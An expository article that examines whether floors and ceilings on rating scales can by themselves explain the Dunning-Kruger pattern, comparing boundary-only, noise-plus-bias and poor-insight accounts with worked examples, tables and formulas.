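# Can bounded scales alone explain the Dunning-Kruger pattern?

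## The Dunning-Kruger pattern and the ways a scale can be bounded

The Dunning-Kruger pattern is that people who score lowest on a test tend to overestimate their result by a lot, while those who score highest tend to underestimate theirs by a smaller amount. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Many writers use "Dunning-Kruger effect" to mean both these data and a cause for them, that unskilled people cannot see their own mistakes, whereas "pattern" here means only the data.

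The cause of the pattern is still in dispute. Some researchers hold that it needs no psychological cause, because a person near the bottom of a scale can hardly guess too low and a person near the top can hardly guess too high. Judging that claim requires knowing which scale is meant, since at least four different limits are called floors or ceilings.

### The quartile plot

Most of the evidence for the Dunning-Kruger pattern comes from graphs that sort people into four groups by test score and compare each group's average self-estimate with its average result. According to the 2024 paper *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, this is the most common way to test for the effect, though many researchers object to it.

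A made-up class of eight students takes a 20-item test, and each student then estimates their percentile rank, the share of a comparison group that a person outperforms. The class uses the scale as Kruger and Dunning explained it to their participants, running from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top).

| Student | Items correct | Actual percentile rank | Estimated percentile rank |
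|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 50 |
| Ben | 9 | 19 | 60 |
| Carla | 11 | 31 | 45 |
| Dev | 12 | 44 | 70 |
| Eva | 13 | 56 | 65 |
| Finn | 15 | 69 | 60 |
| Gita | 16 | 81 | 80 |
| Hugo | 18 | 94 | 70 |

A student's actual rank is the number of classmates they beat, plus one half for the student, divided by eight and expressed as a percentage. Dev beat three people, so his rank is 3.5 divided by 8, or 44 after rounding. The added half keeps the class average at exactly 50. We then split the class into quartiles, four groups of two, and average within each.

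| Quartile | Mean actual rank | Mean estimated rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (Ana, Ben) | 12.5 | 55 | +42.5 |
| Second (Carla, Dev) | 37.5 | 57.5 | +20 |
| Third (Eva, Finn) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Top (Gita, Hugo) | 87.5 | 75 | −12.5 |

The graph has the four groups along the bottom, percentiles up the side, and a line for each of the two columns of means. The line of actual ranks carries no information about the students. Any group ranked against one another on any test gives the same steep line, and the bottom quarter averages 12.5 by definition, as Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is* points out. The height of the self-estimate line shows how optimistic the class is, and its slope shows how closely the estimates follow the scores. In this class it climbs only from 55 to 75. Ana and Ben still rate themselves well below Gita and Hugo,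 so a plot like this doesn't support the common idea that the weakest students think they are the best.

Averaging also hides individual errors. The third quartile looks perfectly calibrated, but Eva guessed nine points too high and Finn nine points too low.

Researchers can draw the same plot with raw scores, the number of items each person answered correctly. In three of their four studies, Kruger and Dunning asked participants to estimate their raw score as well as their percentile rank. The choice of unit matters a great deal for the argument about boundaries.

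### Four limits that go by one name

One limit is the top of the self-rating scale. Hugo's actual rank is 94 and the form stops at 99, so he cannot overstate his rank by more than five points. The limit depends on the form: if it asked for a rating of ability from 1 to 7, a student who felt outstanding could not give a rating above 7.

The test itself sets a separate bound, since nobody can answer fewer than 0 items correctly, or more than 20. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that many people get everything right, and a floor effect when it is so hard that many get nothing right. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023) gives the example of an easy mathematics problem for ten-year-olds. Most pupils with full marks know only their own year's material and some know the next year's, but they all get the same score. How many people reach these limits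 depends on how hard the test is, so a researcher can change that number by changing the items.

Changing the test items does not move the limits of percentile rank, because a rank is a place in an order and no one can place above first or below last. This is true even in a contest with no maximum score, such as how many push-ups a person can do. A percentile scale on a questionnaire has ends for the same reason, so the ends of the rating scale match the limits of rank. They need not match if people rate themselves in another unit, such as how many more or fewer items they got right than the average student.

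The last limit is on quartile errors. Suppose a researcher asks only which quarter of the class each student belongs to. Ana and Ben are in the bottom quarter, so they can err only by naming a higher one, while Gita and Hugo, in the top quarter, can err only by naming a lower one. Krajč and Ortmann (2007), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, build this restriction into a model with four skill levels. The restriction has no exceptions, but it arises because quarters are so coarse. Ben, at the 19th percentile, could easily place himself at the 5th, and that 14-point error disappears if he only has to name his quarter. The usual quartile plot averages the percentile estimates themselves, so it would count Ben's low guess in full.

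These limits can apply separately. Ana is almost last in her class, with only six percentile points below her, but she answered 7 of 20 items correctly and could underestimate her raw score by as many as seven. In *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 study whose title echoes the 1999 paper, the bottom quartile of students averaged 46.8 on an exam and estimated 71.0. These students ranked lowest but still had plenty of room to underestimate their scores.

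### Room, and which way it runs

A person's room is the distance between their true value and an end of the scale, and it limits how far they can err in that direction. Everyone has some room in both directions. On the percentile scale, Ana has 6 points of room to underestimate and 93 to overestimate, while Hugo has 94 to underestimate and 5 to overestimate.

High performers have more room to underestimate themselves than anyone else in the class, but a top student like Hugo lacks room to overestimate himself. If a ceiling is to explain why top students guess low on average, it must do so by removing the high guesses that would otherwise have balanced the low ones.

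Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, illustrate the idea with a brilliant student who usually gets 95 or 99 points out of 100. They write that she would typically predict 85 or 90, because she has little space above her and a lot below. This doesn't quite follow, because the space below her usual score gives her no reason to predict a lower one, and if she knows she usually gets 95, she can predict 95.

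Kruger and Dunning acknowledged from the start that participants so close to the bottom of the distribution could hardly have underestimated themselves, so the real question was how large the overestimates were.

### Censoring and truncation

The end of a scale can affect an uncertain guess in two ways, which give different numbers. Suppose Ana's true rank is 6, and her impression of it is equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct, or 20 points too high. Her possible impressions are then −14, 6 and 26, which average 6, so she has no bias.

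But Ana cannot write −14 on the form. Under censoring, people record a value beyond the end of the scale at the end, or near it. If Ana writes 0 instead of −14, her three possible answers are 0, 6 and 26, which average about 10.7. Her answers are then nearly five points too high on average, even though her impression was unbiased.

Under truncation, Ana rules out −14 from the start because she knows that no rank is below 0. She gives the remaining values, 6 and 26, a chance of one half each. The average is now 16, an overestimate of ten points from the same noise.

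Barchard and Russell distinguish censoring from truncation for data in general: censoring leaves researchers with partial information about the values past a limit, while truncation leaves them with none. In their example, most graduate students get an A, so the grades censor the differences among the strongest. The data are also truncated, because applicants whom the school turned away have no grades there.

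Krajč and Ortmann's model illustrates truncation with skill levels from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A person judges their own level correctly with probability 0.30, and errs by one level with probability 0.22 in each direction and by two levels with probability 0.13 in each direction. At level 1, downward errors are impossible, and dividing the remaining probabilities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.13 by their sum, 0.65, gives 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20. People at level 1 then place themselves at 1.74 on average. Censoring would give 1.48 from the same starting probabilities. At level 2, where an error of one level downward is still possible, the overestimate under truncation shrinks to 0.30 of a level. Levels 3 and 4 mirror levels 2 and 1. Symmetric noise on a scale bounded at both ends therefore raises self-estimates at the bottom exactly as much as it lowers them at the top. The real pattern is asymmetric, so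 a boundary explanation needs another source for the asymmetry.

### Regression toward the mean and the better-than-average effect

Regression toward the mean, which recurs throughout the literature, is the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme, on average, on any other measure that correlates with it imperfectly. Francis Galton described it in 1886 using the heights of parents and children: tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. When two measures have the same mean and spread and a correlation of *r*, people who are *d* points from the mean on one are on average *r* × *d* points from it on the other. At a correlation of 0.4, students 40 points below average in actual rank would put themselves only 16 points below. If the spreads differ, the multiplier is *r* times the ratio of the second spread to the first, so Magnus and Peresetsky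 warn that an imperfect correlation does not guarantee a multiplier below one. To show the effect at a correlation of zero, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American essay and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings. In such data, every quarter rates itself at the 50th percentile on average, so the bottom quarter, whose actual average is 12.5, overestimates itself by 37.5 points with no human judgement involved. Regression toward the mean does not require a bounded scale, and the same formula applies to a scale with no ends.

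The better-than-average effect, which Kruger and Dunning call the above-average effect, is the tendency of people in a group to rate themselves above the group's average. Scientific American cites research in which 93% of Americans think they drive better than average and 90% of teachers think they are more skilled than their peers. Most people can be above the mean if a few very low scores pull it down, but no more than half can be above the median, and percentile ranks compare people with the median. The comparison group also matters. *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a 2026 survey on agricultural issues, asked 2,022 respondents to compare their answers with those of the German population, and about 70% believed they had done better than at least half of it. That is a better-than-average effect only if the respondents know no more than other Germans do.

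On a quartile plot, the effect raises the whole line of self-estimates. The made-up class rates itself at 62.5 on average, which is 12.5 points too high. Subtracting 12.5 from every estimate changes the errors of the four quartiles from +42.5, +20, 0 and −12.5 to +30, +7.5, −12.5 and −25, which is close to symmetrical.

### Why a boundary needs noise

The bounds of a scale can limit errors in self-assessment, but they don't create them. Someone who judges her own rank perfectly and stands at 6 writes 6, whatever the bounds. The same is true in Magnus and Peresetsky's model, which assumes that each student's prediction is the true grade plus random error, censored at 0 and 100. When the random error is zero, average predictions match grades exactly across the scale.

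The noise also has to be large enough to reach the end of the scale. If Ana's impression were off by only 5 points in either direction, her possible answers would be 1, 6 and 11, which average 6, so the floor would have no effect even though it is just as close. With errors of 20 points, the floor distorts her average, while Eva, at 56, can make errors of the same size without reaching either end. Anyone who explains the pattern by boundaries therefore has to say how noisy self-estimates are and compare that noise with how far people are from the ends of the scale.

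The pattern has three competing explanations. Magnus and Peresetsky defend the boundary-only account, in which unbiased but noisy self-estimates on a bounded scale are enough to produce the pattern. In the noise-plus-bias account, it comes from self-estimates that are equally noisy at every skill level, together with a shift common to everyone. Kruger and Dunning's view, the poor-insight account, is that low performers lack the very skill they would need to recognise their errors.

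## The case that boundaries are enough

A floor and a ceiling have equal effects on their own, so a boundary explanation needs a further reason why low scorers misjudge their performance by more than high scorers do. Krajč and Ortmann attribute the difference to the kind of people who take part in these studies.

Krajč and Ortmann wanted an explanation with no bias in it. Earlier critics had combined regression toward the mean with the better-than-average effect, but Krajč and Ortmann objected that this effect is part of what needs explaining. They also cited a meta-analysis of 130 data sets in which Juslin, Winman and Olsson found that people judge their general knowledge quite accurately when the questions are representative, which seemed to be at odds with the 1999 results. Krajč and Ortmann proposed that weak students make "unbiased judgements based on biased information".

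### Most students near the bottom

Kruger and Dunning's participants were Cornell undergraduates. Krajč and Ortmann note that Cornell admitted 29% of its applicants, and few weak school pupils apply there. If talent in the whole population follows a bell curve, Cornell's students come from the far right of the curve, where it drops steeply and then flattens out. Most of them are therefore close to the entry threshold, and only a few are far above it. Krajč and Ortmann call this a J-distribution, although the J faces backwards.

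They illustrate it by spreading 15 people unevenly over the four skill levels of their truncation model.

| Skill level | People | Mean self-placement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 8 | 1.74 | +0.74 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| 4 (best) | 1 | 3.26 | −0.74 |

The errors at levels 1 and 4 are still mirror images, but a quartile plot sorts people into equal groups, here of 3.75 people each. The bottom quarter comes entirely from level 1 and overestimates itself by 0.74 of a level. The pool has so few people at levels 3 and 4 that the top quarter includes all of them and some people from level 2, who overestimate themselves. As a result, the top quarter underestimates itself by only 0.30 on average.

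It has also produced general overconfidence. The 15 people have an average skill of 1.73 and place themselves at 2.12, although none of them has a tendency to flatter themselves. (The working paper prints these averages as 2.88 and 3.26. Those are the values for levels numbered from best to worst, with the true and perceived averages swapped.)

Krajč and Ortmann then repeated the exercise with 101 skill levels, abilities that followed a chi-square distribution with a backward-J shape, and normally distributed errors truncated at the ends of the range. Weak people again moved up and very strong people moved down, but the weak moved much further. The result held when they varied the size of the errors and when they replaced the chi-square distribution with a Pareto distribution, which has a similar shape.

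The errors come from poor feedback. The share of A grades at Cornell rose from 17.5% in 1965 to 40% in 2000, and students learn little about where they stand from a grade that so many others get. Many of the participants were probably in their first year and had received few grades of any kind. A student with the very best marks can still be fairly sure of being near the top, but a student with a B average could hold many different ranks. An error of the same size also shifts a student's estimated rank further where the pool is crowded, because it moves them past more classmates. In the published version of the paper, Krajč and Ortmann call this a signal extraction problem, in which students must infer their own standing from a noisy signal, and they argue that the problem is harder for the unskilled. They assumed errors of the same size for everyone and pointed out that larger errors at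 the bottom, a reasonable assumption, would only strengthen their result.

The floor in this model is the lowest level of talent in the pool, not the zero on a questionnaire. The truncation works only if students know that level, an assumption Krajč and Ortmann justify by pointing to the university's selectiveness and the usual spread of its grades. Students in the model therefore know the pool's lower limit but have only a rough idea of their own place in it, which is possible but a lot to expect of someone in a first semester.

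### The reply from Dunning and Kruger's side

Krajč and Ortmann did not compare their model with data. Dunning, Kruger and two co-authors did so in three studies, reported in *How unaware are the unskilled?* (Schlösser et al., 2013). They tested whether data that show the Dunning-Kruger pattern meet the model's statistical assumptions, and whether the model reproduces people's errors in a data set that does meet them. The model failed to predict the misperceptions of poor performers but did much better with those of top performers. According to *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), Schlösser and colleagues also showed that the assumptions were inconsistent with the 1999 data.

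This weakens the boundary explanation where it matters most, because the large overestimates at the bottom made the pattern famous. Its partial success at the top raises a different problem. If a ceiling accounts for some of the modesty of top performers, they judge themselves more accurately than the 1999 graphs suggest. Schlösser and colleagues note the paradox that Kruger and Dunning may have underrated the accuracy of the people they had claimed were accurate. Kruger and Dunning had a stake in the outcome because they were testing a rival to their own theory, but their test was one that the model's proponents had not attempted.

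Krajč and Ortmann had suggested other tests, such as asking students about their standing early in a semester and later on, when they have had more feedback. Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann (2012), in *Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?*, examined the role of feedback in two studies, one in a natural setting and one more controlled, and paid participants for accurate judgements.

### A statistics exam in Moscow

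Magnus and Peresetsky made Krajč and Ortmann's remark about one-sided errors the core of their own account, but they dropped the J-shaped pool and used real predictions. Their data come from the International College of Economics and Finance in Moscow, where 665 second-year students took a compulsory statistics course between 2016 and 2019. The exam had two 80-minute written parts, each worth 50 points. At the end of the first part, students could predict their total for both parts, from 0 to 100. By then they knew the first part's questions and their own answers, but they had not seen the second part.

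Students earned one extra point if they predicted their final grade to within three points, and 97% made a prediction. The pass mark was 25, so a prediction between 21 and 27 would turn a grade of 24 into a pass. By the third exam of the year, many students who feared failing had worked out that they should predict a grade in that range. Magnus and Peresetsky therefore used only the second exam, when students had seen how the bonus worked but were not yet exploiting it in this way.

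| Year | Students | Mean grade | Mean prediction | Prediction minus grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 144 | 41.8 | 39.0 | −2.76 |
| 2017 | 168 | 33.3 | 38.5 | +5.24 |
| 2018 | 185 | 41.2 | 37.5 | −3.71 |
| 2019 | 168 | 43.0 | 39.3 | −3.65 |

The mean prediction hardly changed from year to year, while the mean grade ranged over ten points. In three years out of four, students were slightly too pessimistic. They estimated their own marks, not their rank among classmates, so the data contain little of the general overestimation found in percentile estimates.

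Magnus and Peresetsky then removed the remaining average error by subtracting each year's mean error from every prediction made that year, so that the average prediction equals the average grade. A prediction of 45 became 39.8 in 2017 and 48.7 in 2018. They did this to filter out differences between cohorts and between exams. As a result, the model can explain only the tilt of the self-estimate line, meaning how much too high the weak students' estimates are and how much too low the strong students' are, compared with the class as a whole. It cannot explain the height of the line, which is well above 50 on Kruger and Dunning's graphs.

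The adjustment also shifts the ends of the scale a little. The lowest prediction anyone could write was 0, but the adjustment turns a raw 0 from 2017 into −5.2 and one from 2018 into 3.7. The model still places the floor at 0 for every year.

### From fixed bounds to random ones

Magnus and Peresetsky's first model has a single unknown. Each student has a latent prediction, an impression that the researcher never sees, which equals the student's actual grade plus a random error:

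latent prediction = grade + error

The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the same for every student. Nobody in this model has poor insight, since weak students' latent predictions are as likely to be too low as too high and are no further off than those of strong students. The written prediction is the latent one, censored at 0 and 100. This is a tobit model, which economists have used for censored data since James Tobin introduced it in 1958.

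The appendix to the 2021 version of the paper contains the formula for the average prediction. In it, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve's area to the left of *z*. For a student with grade *x*, Magnus and Peresetsky measure the distance to each end of the scale in standard deviations, *a* = −*x*/σ for the floor and *b* = (100 − *x*)/σ for the ceiling. The average prediction is then

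*x* · [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + σ · [φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)] + 100 · [1 − Φ(*b*)]

The last term covers students who would have predicted above 100 and write 100 instead. Those who would have predicted below 0 write 0 and add nothing to the sum. Suppose a student is heading for a grade of 10 and σ is 20. The floor is half a standard deviation away, so about 31% of the latent predictions are negative, and the average written prediction is 14.0. For a student heading for 50 with the same noise, the effects of the two limits cancel and the average prediction is 50. When Magnus and Peresetsky drew the curve for σ from 10 to 40, it bent further from the line of perfect prediction as the noise grew, with overestimates at the bottom and underestimates at the top.

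They estimated σ at 12.5 points by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the students' actual predictions most probable. But they were not satisfied with the model, because no student, however weak or strong, predicts a score of exactly 0 or 100.

Their second model keeps the latent prediction but changes what students write when it falls outside the scale. If it is below 0, the student writes a random low number, and if it is above 100, the student writes 100 minus a random number. Two new parameters, σ_u at the floor and σ_v at the ceiling, set how widely these numbers scatter, so the model has three unknowns in all.

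| Method | Noise (σ) | Scatter at the floor (σ_u) | Scatter at the ceiling (σ_v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 12.7 | 22.8 | 31.3 |
| Maximum likelihood, equal scatter | 12.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Least squares | 29.6 | 0 | 33.1 |

With the maximum likelihood estimates, the curve has the expected S-shape, above the diagonal for weak students and below it for strong ones. Magnus and Peresetsky compared it with a smoothed average of the data that assumes no particular model, and found that the two were close for low grades but not for high ones. They attributed the mismatch to the small number of strong students, as only 14% had a grade above 60.

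They then fitted the three parameters by least squares to bring the model's curve as close as possible to the smoothed average. This gave the near-perfect fit that the paper's conclusion rests on. It also more than doubled the estimated noise, from 12.7 to 29.6 points, although the gap between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of only about 13. Maximum likelihood has to account for how widely individual predictions scatter around the grades, whereas least squares has to match only the averages. Other combinations, such as noise of 25 with scatters of 15 and 40, gave curves almost indistinguishable from the best one, so a researcher can't determine how noisy the students are from the shape of the curve alone.

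Both sets of estimates imply odd behavior by students near the floor. Under maximum likelihood, a student with a latent prediction of 2 writes 2, but a slightly less confident student, with a latent prediction of −2, writes about 18 on average. Under least squares, the scatter at the floor is zero, which brings back the hard floor that had been rejected as unrealistic. With noise of 29.6 points, about a quarter of the students heading for a grade of 20 would write exactly 0.

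Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the pattern is a statistical artifact, writing that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature." They think people believe in a psychological cause because the pattern does occur and people do tend to overrate themselves, so it looks as if one must cause the other. They extend the argument to Galton's parents and children, whose heights have soft bounds at perhaps 130 and 230 cm, and suggest that boundaries can explain regression toward the mean in many fields.

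The fit shows only that a model with equal insight at every skill level, and no bias, can produce a curve like the one in the data. The paper does not fit any competing model to the same students' data, so it cannot show that boundaries explain the data better than, say, a straight line with a slope below one. The students also made their predictions with half the exam still to come. Some of their error came from uncertainty about questions they had not yet seen, whereas Kruger and Dunning's participants were judging tests they had finished.

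Simulations support the idea that boundaries can produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In *Study Report*, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) simulated 1,000 people with skills spread along a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and gave them unbiased but noisy estimates of their own skill. On a test with no floor or ceiling, the trend line of these estimates stayed close to perfect accuracy, even when the errors were twice as widely spread as the skills. When they raised the test's floor and lowered its ceiling, the Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared, though they describe the effect as small.

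### The largest error each quarter can make

One can argue from boundaries without a model of noise. *Random number simulation of the Dunning and Kruger experiments*, by e10v, offers an app that challenges the 1999 findings with random data. In a blog post, the same programmer argues from the largest errors people could make. The bottom quarter has an average percentile rank of 12.5, so if everyone in it estimated their rank at 99, they would overestimate themselves by about 87 points on average. The top quarter averages 87.5, so it could overestimate itself by about 12 points at most. If people generally overestimate themselves, the overestimates have to appear mostly at the bottom, because there is little room for them at the top.

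The mathematician who wrote the Scientific American essay similarly writes in The Conversation that the worst test-takers would overestimate themselves the most simply because they are furthest from a perfect score.

The arithmetic is right and does force some asymmetry. According to HSE University's *Statistics Explain Why Less-Competent People Tend to Overestimate Themselves*, participants in the 1999 experiments thought, on average, that they had done better than 66% of their classmates, which is 16 points above the true average of 50. They could not all have overestimated by 16 points, since the top quarter has room for only 11.5. But if everyone in the top quarter had written 99, an average overestimate of 17.5 points in the other three quarters would have been enough to produce the 16-point average. The limits are therefore compatible with a bottom quarter that is 17.5 points too high,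 and equally with one that is 50 points too high, as Kruger and Dunning's was. The maximum-error argument also assumes general overestimation, which a boundary does not explain.

A post on Science 2.0 considers the chance of an error in each direction instead of the largest possible error. It simulates 10,000 people with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and draws each person's perceived ability from a bell curve centred on the true one. Perceived abilities can fall below 0 or above 1, and people are then ranked by them. The bottom quarter still ranks too high, because ranks have a top and a bottom even when the underlying numbers have no limits. The post cautions that the errors must be very large to flatten the line as much as in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 graph, with a standard deviation of about 1 on a scale of length 1. It adds that no amount of noise can lift the whole line above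 the true average, as it is on their graph.

### Beliefs that stop at the end of the scale

Magnus and Peresetsky's students notice the end of the scale only when they come to write a number down. A student who truncates rules out impossible grades from the start, and she might then report the average of the belief that remains. If the belief would otherwise be a bell curve centred on *x* with standard deviation σ, its average after truncation is

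*x* + σ · [φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)] / [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)]

with *a* and *b* as before. The fraction is the correction for the ends. In the middle of the scale, φ(*a*) and φ(*b*) are equal and the correction vanishes. Near the floor, φ(*a*) is much larger than φ(*b*), so the correction is positive. Near the ceiling it is negative by the same amount.

In their appendix, Magnus and Peresetsky use this expression for only one part of their calculation, the average of the latent predictions that fall inside the scale. Here it describes the whole answer. The difference matters for the student heading for a grade of 10 with noise of 20 points.

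| What happens to impossible values | Average answer |
|---|---|
| The student writes 0 (fixed bounds) | 14.0 |
| The student writes a random low number (random bounds, scatter of 24.8) | 20.1 |
| The student rules them out and reports the mean of the rest | 20.2 |

Ruling out impossible values raises the overestimate from 4.0 points with fixed bounds to 10.2 points, without the strange jump at zero that random bounds produce.

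The truncated version also changes what researchers can infer from the scatter of the answers. If every student with a grade of 10 has a belief centred on 10, they all report 20.2, with no scatter. The σ in this formula measures how unsure each person is, and a person can be very unsure and still give a steady answer. A more realistic student starts from an impression that is off by some random amount and adds her uncertainty to that. If the impressions also scatter by 20 points around the true grade, the average answer rises to about 22.6. Her reasoning amounts to Bayesian inference from a flat prior, meaning that she began with no idea of her grade except that it lay between 0 and 100.

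People do something like this when they estimate physical quantities. Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Estimating stimuli from contrasting categories* (2007), had people estimate the sizes of squares from two neighbouring or partly overlapping sets. When squares from the two sets appeared in pairs, participants formed categories of smaller and larger squares and cut off their estimates at the boundary between them. This exaggerated the difference between squares on opposite sides of the boundary, but it made the estimates more accurate on average by removing extreme ones. A person who reports a truncated belief can therefore be judging sensibly even if their estimates are biased near the end of a scale.

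A shift in the average doesn't prove that people truncate, because blending what they remember with a typical value for the category can also shift it. Sampaio and Wang (2018), in *Bayesian average or truncation at boundaries?*, distinguished the two by looking at the whole distribution of errors. Blending moves all answers toward the middle of the category, so the distribution stays symmetrical but its peak moves. Truncation leaves the peak at the true value and produces a long tail on the side away from the boundary.

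Sampaio and Wang used a task in which people see a dot in a circle for a quarter of a second and replace it from memory about three seconds later. People tend to divide the circle into four quadrants without prompting, and they move the dot toward the middle of its quadrant. Among 26 participants, responses shifted by 3.3 degrees on average and their peak shifted by 3.4, which fits blending rather than truncation. But when the experimenters displayed two lines in a V shape around the dot's position while people answered, participants who relied mainly on the lines made highly skewed errors, as expected under truncation.

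A rating scale with 0 and 100 printed at its ends is more like the visible V than the imaginary quadrants, so truncation is a reasonable guess for self-assessment too. But putting a dot back in its place after three seconds is very different from judging one's own grammar, and the experiments concern boundaries that people could see or readily imagine in space. If truncation also affects students' estimates of their test scores, the most common estimate among weak students should be about right, and a tail of much higher estimates should pull up the average.

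The Moscow bonus makes truncation less likely to explain that particular exam. To have the best chance of earning the extra point, a student should name the middle of the seven-point range most likely to contain her grade, which is at the peak of her belief distribution rather than its mean. Truncation at 0 doesn't move a peak at 10, so she should write 10 rather than 20.

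## Accounts that do not rely on boundaries

On a scale with no ends, the boundary-only account would predict no Dunning-Kruger pattern. The noise-plus-bias and poor-insight accounts would still predict one, because neither depends on a floor or a ceiling. Supporters of these two accounts have argued since 2002, mainly about whether weak performers have less insight into their results than strong ones.

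### Equal noise and a shared shift

Krueger and Mueller (2002) published an early reply to Kruger and Dunning, *Unskilled, unaware, or both*. They ran a replication and tested several variables that might link low scores to inflated self-estimates, but found no evidence that any of them did. They argued that regression toward the mean and the better-than-average effect were enough to explain the pattern. When they statistically removed either one, the errors of low and high scorers were no longer asymmetric.

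Burson, Larrick and Klayman wrote the idea as a model in the appendix to *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006):

score = ability + error

self-estimate = ability + error + shift

The two errors are independent, have a mean of zero and are equally large at every level of ability. The common shift is positive when people in general think they did well. In this model, people of low ability judge their own ability as accurately as people of high ability do.

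Take everyone who got a certain score, *x*, on a scale with no ends. If *x* is very low, the group includes some truly weak people and some middling people who had a bad day. Middling people are more common, so the group's average ability is higher than its score. If *V* is the variance of ability, *E* the variance of the test error and *m* the mean, the average ability of the group is

*m* + *k* · (*x* − *m*), where *k* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

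The group's self-estimates start from ability, and the errors in those estimates cancel out on average, so the average self-estimate is this expression plus the shift. Luck on the test makes *k* less than one, so the line on the graph is flatter than the diagonal.

The noise in the self-estimates, with variance *U*, does not appear in *k*. This is why the trend line in Greenberg and Cobeta's simulation stayed close to the diagonal on an unbounded test, however noisy the estimates were. Noise in self-estimates flattens the line only if the estimates have about the same spread as the scores. Researchers can bring this about by converting both to standard scores, and people do something similar when they distrust a shaky impression and move it toward a typical value. When the spreads are equal, the slope is the correlation between scores and self-estimates,

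*r* = *V* / √((*V* + *E*) · (*V* + *U*))

and both kinds of noise reduce it.

The correlation between scores and self-estimates is often around 0.4. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.43 for estimates of rank and 0.47 for estimates of score among 151 current and former university students. Suppose that scores and self-estimates lie on a scale with no lowest or highest value, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.4, that scores average 500, and that self-estimates average 540.

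| Quartile | Mean score | Mean estimate without the shift | Mean estimate with the shift | Error with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 373 | 449 | 489 | +116 |
| Second | 468 | 487 | 527 | +59 |
| Third | 532 | 513 | 553 | +21 |
| Top | 627 | 551 | 591 | −36 |

Without the 40-point shift, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 76 points and the top quarter underestimates itself by 76. Adding 40 points to everyone's estimate raises the bottom quarter's error to 116 points and reduces the top quarter's to 36, a difference of 80 points, or twice the shift. The average estimate equals the actual score about 67 points above the mean, and people who score below that overestimate themselves on average.

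The example also accounts for Krueger and Mueller's result. Removing the shift makes the errors symmetrical, and removing the regression, by setting the correlation to 1, leaves everyone's estimate 40 points too high. A shift of −40 would reverse the pattern, with the top quarter's estimates 116 points too low and the bottom quarter's only 36 too high, much as Burson and colleagues found when they made a quiz harder.

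Magnus and Peresetsky's model predicts no average error on an unbounded scale. On a bounded scale, it predicts a line that bends mostly near the ends, whereas the noise-plus-bias line has the same shallow slope throughout.

Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002) made a similar point with 500 simulated people whose knowledge and self-reported knowledge correlated at 0.19. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 in knowledge and −0.21 in self-report, and the top quarter averaged 1.36 and 0.27. Replication Index's blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes their simulation and repeats the exercise with normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) regard bounded scales as worsening regression to the mean, not causing it.

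An extreme case comes from a Covid-19 quiz that Claessens and colleagues gave to 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but all groups rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, argue that people had no real sense of their knowledge and gave a default answer. If everyone gives the same rating, subtracting quiz scores from it makes the lowest scorers look most overconfident, even though they have no less insight than anyone else.

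Dunning has objected that calling the pattern regression only relabels it, because why self-estimates follow performance so loosely still needs explaining. That is fair, but explaining why people in general judge themselves badly would not show that the weakest performers judge themselves worse than others do, as the poor-insight account claims.

### The same skill for answering and checking

Kruger and Dunning's argument starts with tasks in which people need the same knowledge to do well and to judge how well they did. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar may break it and then see nothing wrong when rereading the sentence. On a multiple-choice test, people choose the option that looks best to them, so their wrong answers tend to look right. Weak performers therefore make more mistakes and lack the knowledge they would need to notice them.

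The number of mistakes alone can produce some of the pattern. If everyone recognised all their correct answers but mistook half of their wrong ones for correct, someone with 5 right out of 20 would estimate a score of 12.5, and someone with 15 right would estimate 17.5. The first would overestimate by 7.5 and the second by 2.5, although both are equally good at spotting errors. The poor-insight account adds to this explanation only if weak performers are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

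Mistaking wrong answers for right ones can't make people underestimate themselves, so Kruger and Dunning gave a separate explanation for why top performers do. Top performers find the test easy and assume that others do too, so they rate their peers too highly and place themselves too low. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a later study by Engeler and Häubl in support. People who did worse than average but believed they had done better mostly misjudged themselves, while people who did better than average but believed they had done worse mostly misjudged others.

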